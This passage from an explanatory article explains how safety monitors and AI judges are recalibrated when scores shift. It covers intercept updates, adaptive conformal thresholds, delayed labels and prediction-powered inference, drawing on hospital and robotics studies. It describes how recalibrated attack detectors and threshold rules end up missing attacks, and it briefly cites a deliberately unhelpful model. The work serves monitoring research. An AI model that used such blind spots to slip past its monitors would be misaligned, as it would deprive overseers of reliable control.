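In the example, this gives (2.48 − 1)/(75 − 1), or 2%, which is correct. But if the harmless scores had risen by 0.35 instead, the alarm rate and the formula's estimate would be the same, while the true rate of harm would be 0.1%. The operator would lower the threshold when they should raise it. A forecaster who can't tell a location shift from a bad figure has the same problem, because one surprising number is compatible with two opposite corrections.

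Afrin and Shihab tested the method of Saerens and colleagues on AI judges that estimate whether an answer is correct. In simulations where only the share of correct answers changed, the method reduced the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true share would have reduced it to 0.173. But on 448 real transfers from one task to another, the method made the judges' probabilities worse in 49% of cases. It was the only method that raised the Brier score on average, by 0.023, though the uncertainty range includes zero. They applied it on top of a slope and constant fitted on the old task, and the slope and constant alone did better.

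The method assumes that only the share of correct answers changes between tasks, but moving to a new task usually changes more than that. It also had only 16 unlabelled scores in each transfer, so noise may account for some of the harm. Reweighting the old answers to resemble the new task made no difference because the two sets of questions hardly overlapped. The same lack of overlap made the conformal method fail in Leong's tests.

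### Updating only the intercept

Hospitals can usually learn whether a patient died, so they can correct a risk model with real outcomes. The smallest update is

new log-odds = *a* + old log-odds,

with *a* chosen so that the predicted number of deaths matches the actual number. Suppose a model gives 1,000 similar patients a 10% risk of death each, but only 60 die. Then *a* is −0.55. A sicker patient whose old prediction was 30% would now get 20%, on the assumption that the same shift applies to everyone.

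A larger update also multiplies the old log-odds by a slope, and a full refit estimates every coefficient again. As with forecasts, the choice depends on the shift. A new intercept suits a drift in level like the one in the Polish intensive care data, but the simulated clinical models with several simultaneous shifts also needed a new slope. The AI judges studied by Afrin and Shihab mostly needed a new slope too. Fitting one slope on all the other tasks together lowered the judges' Brier score by 0.163, almost as much as the 0.171 from using 16 labelled answers on the new task. However, it made 17% of transfers worse, compared with 9% when using the labelled answers.

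Intercept updating is harder for a safety monitor than for a hospital because harm is rarer. The precision of *a* depends mainly on the number of bad outcomes. To get a standard error of 0.1, a hospital where 10% of patients die needs at least 1,100 patients, while a monitor with harm at 0.1% needs at least 100,000 randomly chosen, labelled prompts. Labelling only the alarms takes much less work, but it biases the intercept because it leaves out every low-scoring prompt.

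If doctors in a hospital treat the patients whom the model rates as high-risk, some of those patients survive because of the warning. The hospital would then see fewer deaths than predicted and lower the model's intercept, which would weaken the warnings that prompted the treatment.

Recalibrating on known attacks can also create false confidence about new ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studied detectors of attacks on websites and recalibrated them on the families of attack they had trained on. One family left out of training consisted of attempts to reach files outside the permitted folders. On this family, a detector based on the language model ModernBERT had an AUC of 0.889, but it gave 56% of the attacks a probability of being an attack below 5%. Many of them scored higher than most harmless requests, but their scores fell in a range where almost all the requests in the recalibration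 data were harmless. An analyst relying on the probabilities would have dismissed these attacks, but might still have found some by reviewing requests from the highest score down.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to keep forecast intervals reliable as the world changes. In its simplest form, it widens the interval after an outcome falls outside it and narrows it slightly after an outcome falls inside. For a monitor, the equivalent rule after each harmless prompt is

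new *T* = *T* + γ(alarm − α),

where "alarm" is 1 if the prompt raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the step. With γ at 0.05 and α at 1%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495, and each harmless prompt that passes lowers it by 0.0005. The two balance when exactly 1% of harmless prompts raise an alarm.

The rule corrects false alarms much faster than missed attacks. In the invented example, if all scores rise by 1, causing more false alarms, the threshold makes half of the necessary adjustment after about 230 harmless prompts on average. If all scores fall by 1, causing more missed attacks, this takes about 1,100.

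Its guarantee covers only the long-run average. Intervals can be too wide for part of a period and too narrow for the rest, and still contain the right share of outcomes overall (Li, 2026, *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*). That might satisfy an auditor checking last year's figures, but not a forecaster who needs the next interval to be reliable.

Li therefore studied breaks with a known date, such as the Australian electricity market's move to five-minute settlement in October 2021. An interval based on earlier errors and meant to contain 90% of daily outcomes contained only 51.5% over the next 400 days. One remedy is to discard the old errors on the announced date and calculate the interval from the new ones alone. In simulations with a mean shift five times the standard deviation of the noise, the coverage of these intervals was within 3.5 percentage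 points of the intended 90% on average at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 points for the best of five adaptive methods that weren't given the date.

This should also suit a model update, since the developer knows its date. But setting a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate requires at least about a hundred new scores from harmless prompts, and using stored prompts is better than waiting for traffic. Discarding old errors also wastes information if little has changed. On real streams with smaller breaks, the restarted intervals did no better than ordinary adaptive conformal inference after a market reform, and did worse than all five adaptive methods after central bank decisions.

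Late labels slow the rule further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ steps in effect splits the rule into τ separate sequences, each updated only once every τ steps. In simulations, the harm depended partly on how long the delay was relative to how long errors stay similar. A ten-step delay matters little if errors stay similar for a hundred steps, but it makes the correction nearly useless if they stay similar for only three. Labels that arrive a month late would therefore help little against an attack that lasts a few days.

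### Updating the threshold or the score

The best direct comparison of the two comes from robotics. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a robot control model's activations and raises an alarm if the current attempt at a task seems likely to fail. After every attempt, the monitor receives the outcome and refits the last linear layer of its scoring network, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. It also adjusts its alarm threshold by the adaptive conformal rule, but only after successes, since only a successful attempt can produce a false alarm.

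Restricting the correction to successes matters a great deal. In one simulated set of tasks, the target was false alarms on 10% of successful attempts. Moving the threshold only after successes gave 8% false alarms and flagged 94% of failures. Moving it after every attempt cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29% of failures. This repeats the constant-alarm mistake, because between 17% and 78% of attempts failed, depending on the conditions, and a threshold that allowed alarms on only 10% of all attempts had to miss many of those failures.

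The researchers also ran a version that updated its threshold after successes but kept its score fixed, to compare the two kinds of update. The table gives results for attempts 21 to 60 after each change in lighting, objects, camera position or similar conditions. Both versions kept false alarms at 9% to 10%. The AUC compares attempts at the same task, using only data up to the time of the shortest success.

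| Simulated tasks | AUC, threshold only | AUC, threshold and score | Failures flagged, threshold only | Failures flagged, threshold and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 | 58% | 80% |
| Kitchen goals | 0.698 | 0.748 | 58% | 91% |
| Wider range of disturbances | 0.781 | 0.802 | 90% | 93% |
| Spatial tasks | 0.719 | 0.752 | 39% | 92% |
| Spatial tasks, different control model | 0.663 | 0.656 | 67% | 97% |

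The last two columns exaggerate the benefit of updating the score. Failing attempts in the simulator always run to the time limit, so a late alarm can be correct simply because the attempt has run long. The updated score can learn to use elapsed time directly, but the fixed score's last layer doesn't take it as an input. With the different control model, the share of failures flagged rose by 30 percentage points although the AUC fell slightly, which suggests that much of the gain came from using elapsed time. A fairer comparison counts only alarms raised before the point at which the task's shortest successful attempt ended. On the long tasks, the updated score flagged 48% of failures that early, compared with 39% for the fixed score, and raised fewer early false alarms.

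The researchers then replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots and switched the task or the control model without signalling the change to the monitor. After the switch, the fixed score had an AUC of 0.536, close to chance, and the updated score had 0.656. A threshold rule could not have produced this gain, because AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set. Both scores had an AUC of 0.53 in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated score had risen to 0.71 while the fixed score was at 0.51.

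Updating the score also makes it less accurate when nothing has changed, as intercept correction does to a forecast. Before the switch, the updated score had an AUC of 0.56 and the fixed one 0.62. False alarms rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The method also relies on good labels. Reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the AUC in every test, and losing half of them lowered it by 0.06 on the real runs. People can usually see whether a robot has succeeded, but nobody learns the true label of most prompts that a safety monitor scores. A developer could approximate the method by regularly auditing a random sample of prompts, but harm is so rare that useful labels would arrive far more slowly.

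### Correcting an average with a labelled sample

Some operators need only an average, such as a monitor's error rate or the quality of a new model's answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates it as

average of the judge's labels on all cases + average of (true label − judge's label) on the audited cases.

The second term is the judge's mean residual, so this is the closest counterpart to adding an average of recent forecast errors. One advantage over the economists' version is that the residuals can come from the same period as the cases that need correcting.

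In the earlier example, 400 audits raised an AI judge's estimate of a monitor's error rate from 6% to 8%. If the judge and the auditors disagree on 4% of the audited cases, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 1.0 percentage points. The audits alone would give 1.4 points, so using the judge's labels improves precision as much as about 300 extra audits would. If they disagree on 12%, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the operator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. A later version of the method avoids most of this loss of precision by giving an unreliable judge less weight.

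The audited cases have to be a random sample of the traffic in question. A residual measured on one model can be badly wrong for another, as happened with Landesberg and Narayan's deliberately unhelpful model. The correction also leaves every individual score unchanged, so an operator can learn from it that the monitor now misses more attacks, but the monitor will still miss them.

### The corrections compared

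| Method | Labels needed | Shift repaired | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on harmless prompts | Prompts known to be harmless, stored or recent | Harmless scores move, or all scores move together | Looks successful even if the monitor misses most attacks |
| Hold the alarm rate constant | None | All scores move together while the rate of harm stays the same | Raises the threshold when attacks increase |
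| Adjust for a changed rate of harm | None beyond the original training labels | Harm becomes more or less common | Treats a drift in scores as a change in harm |
| Update the intercept | Outcomes for a random sample of recent cases | The level of the log-odds changes | Leaves a wrong slope in place; needs many cases if harm is rare |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Which recent cases were harmless | Lasting shifts in harmless scores | Slow after scores fall; becomes the constant-alarm rule if applied to all cases |
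| Refit the last layer of the score | The outcome of every case, or of a regular random sample | Ranking failure | Adds noise when nothing has changed; sensitive to wrong labels |
| Add the mean residual to an average | Trusted labels on a random sample of the same traffic | Bias in an estimated average | Repairs the estimate but not the monitor |
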